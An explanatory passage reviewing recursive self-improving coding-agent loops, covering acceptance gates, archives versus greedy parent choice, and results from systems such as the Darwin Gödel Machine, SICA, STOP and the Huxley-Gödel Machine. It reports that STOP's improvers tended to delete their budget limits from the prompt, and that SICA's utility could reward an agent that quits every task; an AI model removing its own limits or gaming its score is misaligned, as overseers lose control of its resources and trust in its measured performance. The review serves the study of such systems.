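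The experiments used 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the agent solved 29 tasks when all of Sengupta's algorithms were switched off. It solved 36 when only the gate was switched on, even though the gate accepted no edits and the scaffold stayed the same. A greedy rule comparing these two results would have accepted the unchanged program as a large improvement.

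The full system solved 34 tasks, and Sengupta credits the five extra tasks to the system's algorithms. That lead may be noise, since two runs of the same scaffold differed by seven tasks, although a similar lead of four appeared with another model. The full system ran without the gate because a round with the gate took about 90 minutes, while the other scheduled algorithms took seven minutes combined.

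*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks separately at the tasks an incumbent fails and the tasks it solves, because a scaffold edit often starts from a failure and may fix it while breaking something that worked. The paper's first rule accepts an edit only if its gain on the failed tasks outweighs the largest loss the rule allows on the solved tasks, plus a margin for measurement error. If the incumbent solves 60% of its tasks and the rule allows an average change of five points on those tasks, the overall score could fall by 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. The gain on the failed tasks must then add more than 3 points plus the margin to the overall score.

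This rule blocks improvement near a perfect score. An agent that solves 96% of its tasks can gain at most four points, but the rule subtracts 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points for possible losses. A second rule avoids this ceiling by measuring the candidate's actual losses. The possible gains still shrink as the agent improves, so the number of tests needed to detect them grows, in the worst case, at least in inverse proportion to the distance from a perfect score.

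Cai and colleagues also estimated how many good edits a strict gate can miss. Language-model agents produced 288 scaffold edits for DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, and the gate, which tested each edit on 48 tasks, accepted two. On other tasks, between 26% and 39% of the edits appeared to meet the required standard, depending on how the agents had produced them, though these estimates were very uncertain. Further runs of three promising edits confirmed that one the gate had rejected improved scores on those tasks by at least 5.6 points. A loop like this may therefore stall because it has too little test data rather than because it lacks good candidates.

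### Accepting whatever seems no worse

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a simpler gate. An agent studies its failures on one set of tasks and proposes edits to its scaffold, while a second set stays hidden from it. The gate accepts an edit if the number of passes doesn't fall on either set and rises on at least one. For SWE-bench Verified, the sets contain 67 and 33 tasks, and the agent attempts each task twice.

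This rule stops only some lucky candidates. If every attempt were a coin toss, an edit with no effect would pass about 28% of the time, and one that made the agent three points worse would pass about 13% of the time. Real attempts are less random than coin tosses, so these figures are only a rough guide. The loop also merges all the edits it accepts in a round, and has no step for rejecting the merged version if the edits work badly together.

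The final scaffolds outperformed the first ones on both sets for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. Some gains are far too large to be luck. GLM-5's pass rate on the hidden tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark that involves using several apps, rose from 41.1% to 77.8%. But on SWE-bench Verified, its hidden-set pass rate rose only from 48.5% to 50.0%, or one more pass in 66 attempts. The gate used the hidden set for every decision, so selection probably inflated these results.

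Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, point out that hiding the tasks doesn't solve this problem, because each decision based on them influences the next candidate. They recommend fresh tasks in every round and calculate how large a lead a candidate would need to be accepted. With ten candidates in each of ten rounds, 500 fresh tasks per round and a total error allowance of 5%, the lead would have to be more than 17 points. With 60 tasks per round, it would have to be about 50 points. If each version's score can differ by up to some amount from how well it meets the designers' real goal, the required lead grows by twice that amount.

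A rule that explicitly allows small losses can do damage even without noise. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, which looks at diagnostic software that its makers want to keep updating after regulators approve it. Under one rule they considered, an update may be worse on some measures, by up to a small set margin, if it is better on at least one.

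Suppose a test for a disease has two measures, the share of sick people it detects and the share of healthy people it clears, and the margin allows each to fall by up to one point per update. The first update lowers detection by 1 point and raises clearance by 0.1. The second lowers clearance by 1 point and raises detection by 0.1. Both updates pass, but together they lower each measure by 0.9 points. After 20 updates that alternate in this way, each measure has fallen by nine points. Medical researchers call this slow deterioration bio-creep. A time limit can cause similar drift with exact scores, but here the measured scores themselves fall.

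Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies. One always compared updates with the original software, which limits the total loss but lets a later update undo every gain made since. Another compared each update with the latest approved version, so small losses could add up. This gradual decline, called bio-creep, occurred regularly under such policies. Policies that also limited wrong approvals over the whole series reduced it without rejecting many more good updates. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this work as an important forerunner of theirs. Feng and colleagues had already bounded the chance of any bad approval over an unlimited period and noticed that the power to approve good updates declines as the error allowance runs out.

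These guarantees assume that patients keep coming from the same population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) considers the case where the population changes, so the earlier error control no longer holds. A self-improving coding agent has the same problem when its users give it new kinds of work, because an edit that passed on the old tasks may do harm on the new ones.

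## Building on the best version or keeping an archive

A better gate can't help when reaching a higher score requires first accepting a lower one. Suppose a coding agent scores 0.50. One edit adds a tool for searching code, but the agent's instructions don't explain it, so the agent misuses it and scores 0.45. A second edit explains the tool, and the score rises to 0.70. A greedy loop that tries one edit at a time rejects the tool because it lowers the score, so the loop never reaches 0.70.

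If no other single edit raises the score either, the agent is at a local optimum. It is at least as good as every program one edit away, but not the best program overall. This can happen even when the scorer is exact.

The loop could try edits in pairs. If a program has 1,000 possible edits, and each edited program has about 1,000 of its own, there are about a million pairs to test. In one of the experiments below, testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. At that price, testing each edit alone would cost $350,000, and testing every pair would cost about $350 million.

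The loop can instead keep an archive. It stores the program that scored 0.45 and may later choose it as a parent, leaving only one more edit to find. This takes fewer tests only if the loop chooses parents well, since trying every edit on every stored program would again take a million tests. If only 20 of the 1,000 edits leave the score at 0.45 or above, and the loop builds on just those 20, it needs about 21,000 tests. An archive therefore helps most when the first edit lowers the score by only a few points. If that edit cut the score to 0.05, the loop would have little basis for picking the resulting program over hundreds of other failures.

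Whether a program is at a local optimum also depends on how large one edit may be. A language model can add a tool and its instructions in the same edit, so the loop doesn't have to keep an intermediate version that has only one of them and scores no better.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests and its single current program with an archive. The archive starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Only the scaffold around the language models changes during the run, not the models themselves.

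Each round begins with the choice of a parent. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has *n* children that can still edit code, its weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

The chance of choosing an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has three working children has a weight of 0.125. One that solves 45% and has no children has a weight of 0.38, so the loop is three times as likely to pick it. An agent that solves 20% and has no children still has a weight of 0.047. Only agents with a perfect score are never chosen.

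Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement, written as a request to a software developer. The parent then makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.

Testing happens in stages so that weak agents use little of the budget. On SWE-bench Verified, each new agent first attempts ten tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive then attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

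Every new agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score. The score affects only how often it becomes a parent. The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents or storing agents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. It could now view part of a file and replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. It also made several attempts at each task and used a model to pick the best one.

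A separate run used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark and from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises that guided the search. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so part of the larger gain on the 50 probably came from selecting agents by their scores on those exercises.

In the line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the new agents in rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. The tests were noisy, so these agents may have been unlucky rather than worse. Either way, a greedy rule would have rejected them and ended the line that produced the best agent.

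### What the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part changed, a method known as ablation. The table gives the best success rate of each version.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive, but the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
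| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did by far the worst. It kept the latest agent that could still edit code, even if that agent scored lower than the one before, so it could lose earlier gains for good. This differs from the greedy rule, which would have kept the better agent.

The version that always builds on the best agent is a much fairer test of greedy search. It gained 19.7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points on Polyglot, about two thirds of the full system's gains of 30.0 and 24 points.

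That estimate is rough. The eight-point difference on Polyglot is only four exercises. The full system averaged 40.7% over three runs there, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but each ablation has one published result. The full system also cost more to run on SWE-bench, at about $22,000 over about two weeks, compared with about $10,000 each for the run without an archive and the run with a fixed editor. All three runs had 80 rounds, but the full system's lead over the other two may come partly from the extra computation.

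The improvements didn't always carry over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting scaffold. But the scaffold from the Polyglot run raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. That run had used o3-mini, another OpenAI model, to solve the exercises, and much of what the search found may have been specific to o3-mini.

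SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its value. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 didn't solve reliably. Of these, 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions or check for features missing from the task description. All the leading models OpenAI examined could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, so they must have seen them in training.

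These problems distort comparisons between scaffolds less than comparisons between models. In the SWE-bench run, the starting agent solved 20.0% of tasks and the best agent solved 50.0%. Both used the same Claude model, so memorised solutions alone wouldn't explain the difference. But if that model had seen some of the tasks, 50.0% overstates how well the best agent would do on unfamiliar ones.

### A coding agent that always builds on its best version

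In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) chose parents greedily. Their system, SICA, keeps all earlier versions and their results, but only the best version so far writes the next one. That version can search the records of the others for ideas.

"Best" here includes speed and cost. For a task score *p* between 0 and 1, a cost of *c* dollars and a time of *t* seconds, the utility is

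$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

The system stops an agent after 300 seconds and then halves its utility for that task.

This formula could reward giving up. An agent that solves 20% of its tasks, at $2 and 150 seconds each, scores 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.425. An agent that quits every task immediately, at no cost, scores 0.5. The second agent would be chosen over the first to write the next version, and would presumably quit that task too. SICA's starting agent avoided this problem because it averaged about 50% over four benchmarks, which gives it a utility of about 0.59 if the benchmarks count equally.

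The success rate on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. The rate fell from 44% to 27% in round 13, then reached its peak in round 14. The drop did not last because an earlier, better version wrote the next one instead of the weak version from round 13.

The time limit explains part of the gain. Robeyns and colleagues note that the limit of five minutes per task lowered the early scores, and that much of the first improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing. With more time, the starting agent might have solved more of the tasks.

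They also noticed that early ideas strongly influenced later ones. If the first suggestions were poor, such as a fixation on caching open files, later rounds often produced variations on them. Keeping records of failed versions as a warning didn't reliably prevent this. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, finds the same weakness in other systems that refine a single version. It reports that such systems need few tests and are easy to audit, but often get stuck when an early design choice restricts later edits or when fixing one group of tasks breaks another.

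In a later comparison, SICA got stuck because it sent the language model more text than the model could take in at once. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) gave SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and its own archive-based method the same starting agent, the same models and a budget of 800 test runs each. After 360 runs, every attempt SICA made to modify itself failed for this reason, and it produced no further versions.

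SICA rose from 40.0% to 50.0% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks before it broke down. The Darwin Gödel Machine used its whole budget and reached 53.3%, solving only two more tasks than SICA. On Polyglot, SICA didn't break down and reached 25.4%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 27.1%.

The greedy choice of parent probably made the breakdown permanent. A failed self-modification doesn't lower the parent's score, so the loop picks the same parent again and runs into the same error. A loop that sometimes picks another parent has a chance to continue.

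### Losing the ability to edit code

A self-editing agent can also cause such a breakdown itself. Suppose it rewrites its file-editing tool and introduces a bug that stops the tool from saving changes. The agent can't repair the tool, because that would require editing a file. If the loop has overwritten the previous version, only a person can restart the loop.

The greedy rule catches this mistake, because an agent that can't save changes solves no coding tasks and scores 0. It can miss a narrower fault, such as when an agent handles the small projects in its test set but fails on its own longer code.

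These failures are common. In the SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, only 51.3% of the new agents, or about 41 of 80, could still edit code. Only 32.5%, or 26 of 80, could do so in each of two other runs, one without an archive and one where the starting agent made every edit. The starting agent kept its own ability because it never changed, but its edits often left the new agents unable to edit code.

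*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, a system with a single incumbent. In each round, the incumbent proposes several improvements and implements each one in a separate copy of itself. It then compares the copies' code, works out which changes fit together, and writes a new version that combines them. The only tests are automatic checks that the new version compiles, can call its tools and runs through its main steps. If a check fails, the incumbent stays.

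ELITE improved from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% on the same tasks but took 8.8 times as long. When Ren and colleagues removed the checks that filter out broken versions, performance fell sharply.

ELITE can get past some local optima without an archive. It combines several changes before anyone measures their effect, so a new tool and its instructions can enter together even if the tool alone would lower the score. However, ELITE never measures how well a new version does its work, so it accepts and builds on a version that passes all the checks but is worse at solving problems.

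### Getting more out of each test

Most systems test their candidates, which uses much of their budget. One way to run fewer tests is to predict which edits are worth testing. Darzi and colleagues first test 96 scaffold edits, four times each on 16 problems. They use the results to fit a formula that predicts an edit's score from the parent's score and eight numbers computed from the text of the edit. In each of the next 24 rounds, a language model proposes eight edits, and the loop tests only the one with the highest predicted score. The archive holds the four best versions found so far.

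A second variant used the same archive but ranked edits by the parent's score alone, so in effect it always built on the best version. A third chose parents using Wang and colleagues' method. All of them had the same number of tests. On HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python problems, each run had 8,496 tests.

Darzi and colleagues ran each method twelve times, which let them calculate 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true differences consistent with the data. The table gives the full prediction method's lead on 100 HumanEval+ problems not used in the search.

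| Model | Compared with | Lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ranking by the parent's score alone | 2.83 | 0.65 to 5.01 |
| GPT-4o | Parent choice as in Wang and colleagues | 1.92 | −0.87 to 4.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ranking by the parent's score alone | 1.25 | −0.83 to 3.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The best of the 96 initial edits | 1.50 | −1.68 to 4.68 |

Only the first interval excludes zero. The other three are consistent with no difference, but also with a gain of three points or more. On Polyglot, the method beat ranking by parent's score by 4.8 points with Claude and 5.4 with GPT-4o, but no intervals were published for these differences.

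The last row of the table counts most against elaborate search methods. With Claude, trying 96 edits and keeping the best one raised the success rate from 82.3% to 85.1%, and all the later rounds of prediction and selection raised it only to 86.6%. The predictions were weak, with a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.34 with the measured scores (1 would be a perfect ranking). The initial measurements for the formula used 72% of the HumanEval+ tests.

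Another way to run fewer tests is to learn more from those already done. In most systems, an agent plans its next edit from the record of one failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added two kinds of comparison. An agent can compare its own attempts at two different tasks, which helps to separate a general weakness from a one-off mistake. It can also compare its failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the difference suggests what to change. Both comparisons use records already in the archive, so they require no further tests.

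With 200 test runs and 24 self-edits, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised an agent's score on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine of Wang and colleagues reached 73.3% from the same start. On a Polyglot subset, both systems started at 50.8%; the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 93.2% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%.

The SWE-bench lead is three tasks out of 60 and could easily be luck. The Polyglot lead is much larger, but one ablation suggests that single runs vary by several points. Without comparisons between agents, the system still compared each agent's own attempts and reached 74.6%, below the 77.9% of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither kind of comparison. Either comparing an agent's own attempts lowers the score by itself, which seems unlikely, or chance accounts for a few points in these results. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that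 the cost of the experiments limited the number of runs.

The scaffold from the Polyglot run also raised the success rate on a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold lowered it to 13.3%.

An archive can supply parents for new versions or evidence from past attempts. A greedy loop can get much of the benefit of that evidence if it keeps records of rejected candidates, which the 2012 design did not do.

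### When the greedy rule is enough

Greedy search works very well on some problems. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) had a fixed language model write 512 edits of the best program so far, kept the best edit if it scored at least as high as that program, and repeated this without an archive. One task was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. After 14 rounds and less than five hours, the method found a sum of 2.6359831, a record among published methods. AlphaEvolve, a more complex system from Google DeepMind, had reached 2.6358628.

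The greedy method also beat AlphaEvolve on a problem posed by Paul Erdős about overlapping functions, although another system has done better. It did worse than AlphaEvolve on a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of numbers. Beck and colleagues tried adding mechanisms for diversity, exploration and combining solutions, but found none necessary.

Their conditions suit the greedy rule unusually well. A computer can check a packing of circles exactly and within seconds. The aim is one good packing, not a program that keeps performing well on new tasks, so a lucky find counts in full. With 512 edits per round, there is a fair chance that one makes two helpful changes at once. The programs don't write their own successors, so a bad edit can't damage the search.

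*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) extends the case for simple methods to the design of agent scaffolds. The paper compares purpose-built evolutionary systems with two basic methods: sampling programs from a language model at random, and sampling them in sequence with earlier programs as a guide. Under equal budgets, at least one of the basic methods matched or beat the evolutionary system in all four areas the paper covers. This is evidence against complex systems rather than for the greedy rule, since neither basic method has to build on the best program.

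For agents that edit themselves, the evidence favours keeping old versions but is weaker on how often to build on them. The run that kept only the latest working agent made little or no progress, so a loop needs some way to return to earlier versions. SICA had one and still got stuck, because it always returned to the same parent. Always building on the best agent gave about two thirds of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain, though these may have been single runs. AIDE² also succeeded with a greedy rule, but a separate, fixed agent wrote its proposals, so a bad edit could not break the agent making the edits.

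Storing a scaffold takes almost no space, since it is only text. The main drawback of an archive is the time spent testing parents that lead nowhere. A sensible loop would therefore store every version that still works, build on the best one while it keeps producing improvements, and go back to others when the improvements stop. The parent of the next candidate doesn't have to be the version that people use. A loop can explore from an agent that scores 0.45 while its users keep the one that scores 0.50, and switch them to a new version only after it passes a strict gate on fresh tasks.

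## Whether a better program is also better at improving itself

A loop that builds on its highest-scoring programs relies on the assumption that a program that does better on the test tasks will also write better successors. This assumption mixes up three qualities. Task skill is how well a program solves the test problems. Editing skill is how much its edits improve a given program within a given budget. Descendant quality is how good the later programs in its line become.

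Suppose agent A solves 60% of its tasks, but edits by A and its descendants bring no gain on average. Agent B solves 50%, and every edit in its line adds two points. The greedy rule selects A, but after six edits B's line has reached 62% while A's is still at 60% on average. High-scoring descendants don't prove that an agent edits well either, because a child inherits most of its parent's code.

The assumption is plausible for coding agents, since editing a scaffold is a coding task. It fails more easily for agents that do other tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry, which needn't make it better at changing its own code.

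### A model with a perfect score

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) defines a recursive self-improver as a finite set of programs, a score for each, and a current program. The current program generates another program from the set and is replaced by it if the new one has a better score. This is the greedy loop with exact scores. Wang then requires each program to generate its candidates with fixed probabilities, so it can't learn from earlier rounds.

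A program's score in this model is the average number of rounds the loop will need to get from that program to the best one in the set, rather than its skill at a task. Lower scores are better. The number of rounds depends on which candidates the gate accepts, and the gate accepts candidates based on their scores. Wang avoids this circularity by giving the best program a score of 0 and working outwards from it, each time scoring the unscored program with the fewest expected rounds to go.

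One of Wang's examples has four programs. The best is *p*₁. Program *p*₂ generates *p*₁ with a probability of 75%, so it needs 4/3 rounds on average. Program *p*₃ generates each of the four with a probability of 25%. It can jump straight to *p*₁ or move to *p*₂ first, and otherwise it stays where it is, so its expected number of rounds *E* satisfies

$$E = 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}E$$

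which gives 8/3. Program *p*₄ never generates *p*₁ directly but often generates *p*₂, and it needs about 3.06 rounds.

Wang simulated random sets of up to 1,048,576 programs. The first program picked its candidates from the whole set, and each of the others picked from a random group of 10 to 100. The expected number of rounds grew with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added a roughly constant number of rounds, whereas it would double the time needed for blind guessing.

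This result depends heavily on the score. Wang notes that computing it beforehand takes longer than checking every program to find the best one, so the simulated loop saves no time overall. The random groups probably matter just as much. If each program can jump to 50 others anywhere in the set, there are over six million possible routes of four jumps, more than the number of programs in the set. Real programs mostly generate variations on themselves. If the million programs were arranged in a row and each could generate only its neighbours, the search could take up to a million rounds even with a perfect score.

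In the model, every round is also equally long, and every test is exact and uses no computation. Wang leaves noisy or biased scores as an open problem and suggests a practical alternative to the precomputed score, which is to give each program a program-design task that can be graded and judge it by the result.

### Scoring a program by what it improves

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, did something close to this in 2023. Its programs are improvers. An improver receives a piece of code and a way of scoring it, and may call a language model. The first one, written by people, picks the best of several versions that the model suggests. Zelikman and colleagues rate an improver *I* by the average score of the programs it returns:

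$$\hat u(I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\big(I(u_i, s_i)\big)$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the starting solution for task *i* and *u*ᵢ is that task's scorer. This measures editing skill directly, at least for ordinary programs. To improve itself, the improver receives its own source code as the starting solution and *û* as the scorer.

Each level has a budget that limits running time, calls to the model and calls to the scorer. Usage multiplies across levels, so if an improver may test ten possible successors, and each successor may call the model 20 times on each of five tasks, one round can take 1,000 model calls, not counting those that write the successors. Zelikman and colleagues put the limits into the scorer's description because later improvers tended to delete them from the prompt.

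In the main experiment, the programs had to learn a hidden rule from examples. The rule gives whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a ten-bit string is odd or even, but some of the examples have the wrong answer. With GPT-4, average results on fresh examples rose over the first three rounds, though not in every run. With GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, they fell. STOP has no separate check to prevent such a decline, since whatever the current improver returns becomes the next improver.

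Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers from the GPT-4 runs and tried it on five new tasks, without further changes.

| Task | First improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Hidden rule, no wrong reports | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Splitting a network (max-cut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| String puzzle | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to places | 20.6% | 22.1% |

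Both improvers began with the same solutions, so the difference comes from how each one improved them. The models are now very old, but the experiment is still one of the clearer demonstrations that a loop can raise editing skill. It doesn't show that the improved version was better at improving *itself*. Zelikman and colleagues mention the gap between these two skills as one reason individual runs sometimes got worse.

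### Judging a version by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates a program's promise from its descendants' results. Its name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants. If *C*(*a*) is the clade of agent *a* at the end of the run and *U* is an agent's true success rate, Wang and colleagues define the agent's clade-metaproductivity as

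$$\text{CMP}(a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

This is the expected success rate of the best agent the line will produce. Nobody can know it during the run, so the loop pools all the tests run in the clade so far and uses the share passed as an estimate.

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 20 and 22 of 60. Its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants, has passed 72 of 180, or 40%. Agent B passes only 24 of 60, but its children pass 33 and 30, so its clade has passed 87 of 180, or 48%. A loop that used the agents' own scores would favour A as a parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B.

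The loop chooses an agent partly at random. It draws a number for each agent, usually close to the clade's pass rate but with a wider spread if the clade has had few tests, and picks the agent with the highest number. The draws become less random as the budget runs out. The loop also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can drop a weak one early. It adds a new agent only when the number of tests, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, it has about 55 agents, with an average of 15 tests each.

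To compare selection rules, Wang and colleagues analyzed finished runs of three systems. For each agent, they measured how closely the number its system would have used to choose parents correlated with the best score among that agent's descendants. When checking the clade estimate, they left out the agent's own tests and the branch containing its best descendant, so that the estimate didn't include the score it was meant to predict. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. The weighted figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests.

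| System | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA (own score) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (own score) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (clade) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score is thus a weak but still useful guide to how well its descendants will do. It is less certain how much better the clade estimate is. On SWE-bench, its unweighted lead over SICA's rule is small, and each system's figures come from its own run, so they describe different agents. An agent that the loop often picks as a parent also has more descendants, which tends to raise the best score among them.

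Wang and colleagues also prove that a loop with access to every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's success rate counts, tests are repeatable, each self-modification uses one unit of budget, and proofs use none. The machine receives a parent, its child and the remaining budget, and either accepts or rejects the child.

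These assumptions remove most of what made the Gödel machine impractical. The original machine runs only once, and searching for a proof during that run takes time away from earning reward. The theorem also applies to the true CMP, not the estimate. A clade with one excellent agent and ten poor ones has a high CMP but may have a low pooled pass rate. The loop reduces this error by testing successful agents more often, which gives them more weight, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be close to the true value.

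In the comparison that also included SICA, each system could run up to 800 tests, though on SWE-bench SICA could no longer modify itself after 360. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 30.5% on Polyglot, compared with 53.3% and 27.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The SWE-bench lead is two tasks and could be luck. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used much less processor time on SWE-bench, 517 hours compared with 1,231, but much of that saving may come from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from choosing better parents.

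A longer run, with 8,000 tests, improved a stronger starting agent from 53.2% to 61.4% on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The gain carried over to new problems, though it was smaller. On tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that aren't also in SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent solved 34.8% and the improved agent solved 40.1%.

### Stronger models, similar edits

If editing ability rose with task ability, stronger language models would write clearly better edits. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, tested this by separating the model that edits a scaffold from the model that uses it. Each of seven editor models wrote reusable instructions called skills and, on one benchmark, also changed prompts and memories. Lin and colleagues then measured the average gain across three agents that used the edited scaffolds.

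The best and worst editors differed by at most 3.1 points on any of the three benchmarks, and the order changed from one benchmark to the next. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain on one of them, 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for the far stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On one task, both models wrote essentially the same procedure, which told the agent to include a filter it had been leaving out. Either version let the agent solve the task.

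Averaging may hide larger differences between editors. Two of the three agents already solved over 70% of the SWE-bench tasks and gained less than three points there from any of the editors used to measure the benefit, so even a much better editor had little room to show an advantage. On another benchmark, one agent's score varied by 5.1 points depending on which editor wrote the edits. The edits were also mostly written advice, which is easier to produce than new control code.

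Models differed much more in how much they benefited from the edits than in how well they wrote them. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B started at 20.7% and gained up to 19.3 points, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 74.2% and gained 2.6, and the weak Qwen3-32B started at 3.6% and gained 4.4. The weak model had room to improve, but on a benchmark built around skills, it loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts, compared with about 96% for the strongest models. When an agent edits itself, its next score depends on both how good the edit was and how well the agent can use it.

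Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, found a similar pattern in a system that can change both its scaffold and its model's weights. They compared a self-editing Qwen3.8-27B with outside editors based on two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. When the goal was to improve factual knowledge, the self-editor raised its score on a set of short questions from 82.0% to 88.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra left it at 82.0%. The outside editors weren't consistently better on other goals either. All three editors could use 30 hours, but in the main comparison the self-editor worked for 25 to 29 hours, GPT-6 Astra for four to seven, and GPT-5.6 Sol for little more than one. Persistence may therefore explain part of the result.

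### What improved in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when agents edited themselves than when the starting agent made every edit. Its designers took this as a sign that agents that get better at coding also get better at editing themselves. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) looked for this effect in the system's public logs and didn't find it. In the SWE-bench run, if anything, a parent agent that scored ten points higher produced edits that gained 1.5 points less, although the data are also consistent with no relation. The average gain per edit fell by about two points every ten generations.

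A typical edit repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. The best agent's score could still rise steeply because edits varied widely and the loop could keep building on the lucky ones. After allowing for test noise, the true effects of edits had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. The best of five such edits would improve its parent by about seven points even if the average edit brought no gain. In Rong He's simulations with an average effect of zero, the highest score reached a median of 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. The simulations used settings from the same run, so they can't rule out that agents got better at editing, but they show that the best score can rise even if agents don't.

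Self-editing did affect the share of new agents that worked at all, which rose from 43% in the first half of the SWE-bench run to 55% in the second. When the starting agent did all the editing, the share fell from 42% to 23%, perhaps because the code it had to edit became less and less like its own. Self-editing agents therefore kept up with their own changes. This is valuable but limited as a source of growth, because a success rate of 43% can rise by a factor of at most 2.3.

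Better coding could also help the agent only to carry out edits, because a separate, unchanging model decided what each edit should do.

### Making the editor editable

Hyperagents remove that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that can rewrite any of the program's code, including its own. Zhang and colleagues kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, and in their main experiments the language model, the scorer and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

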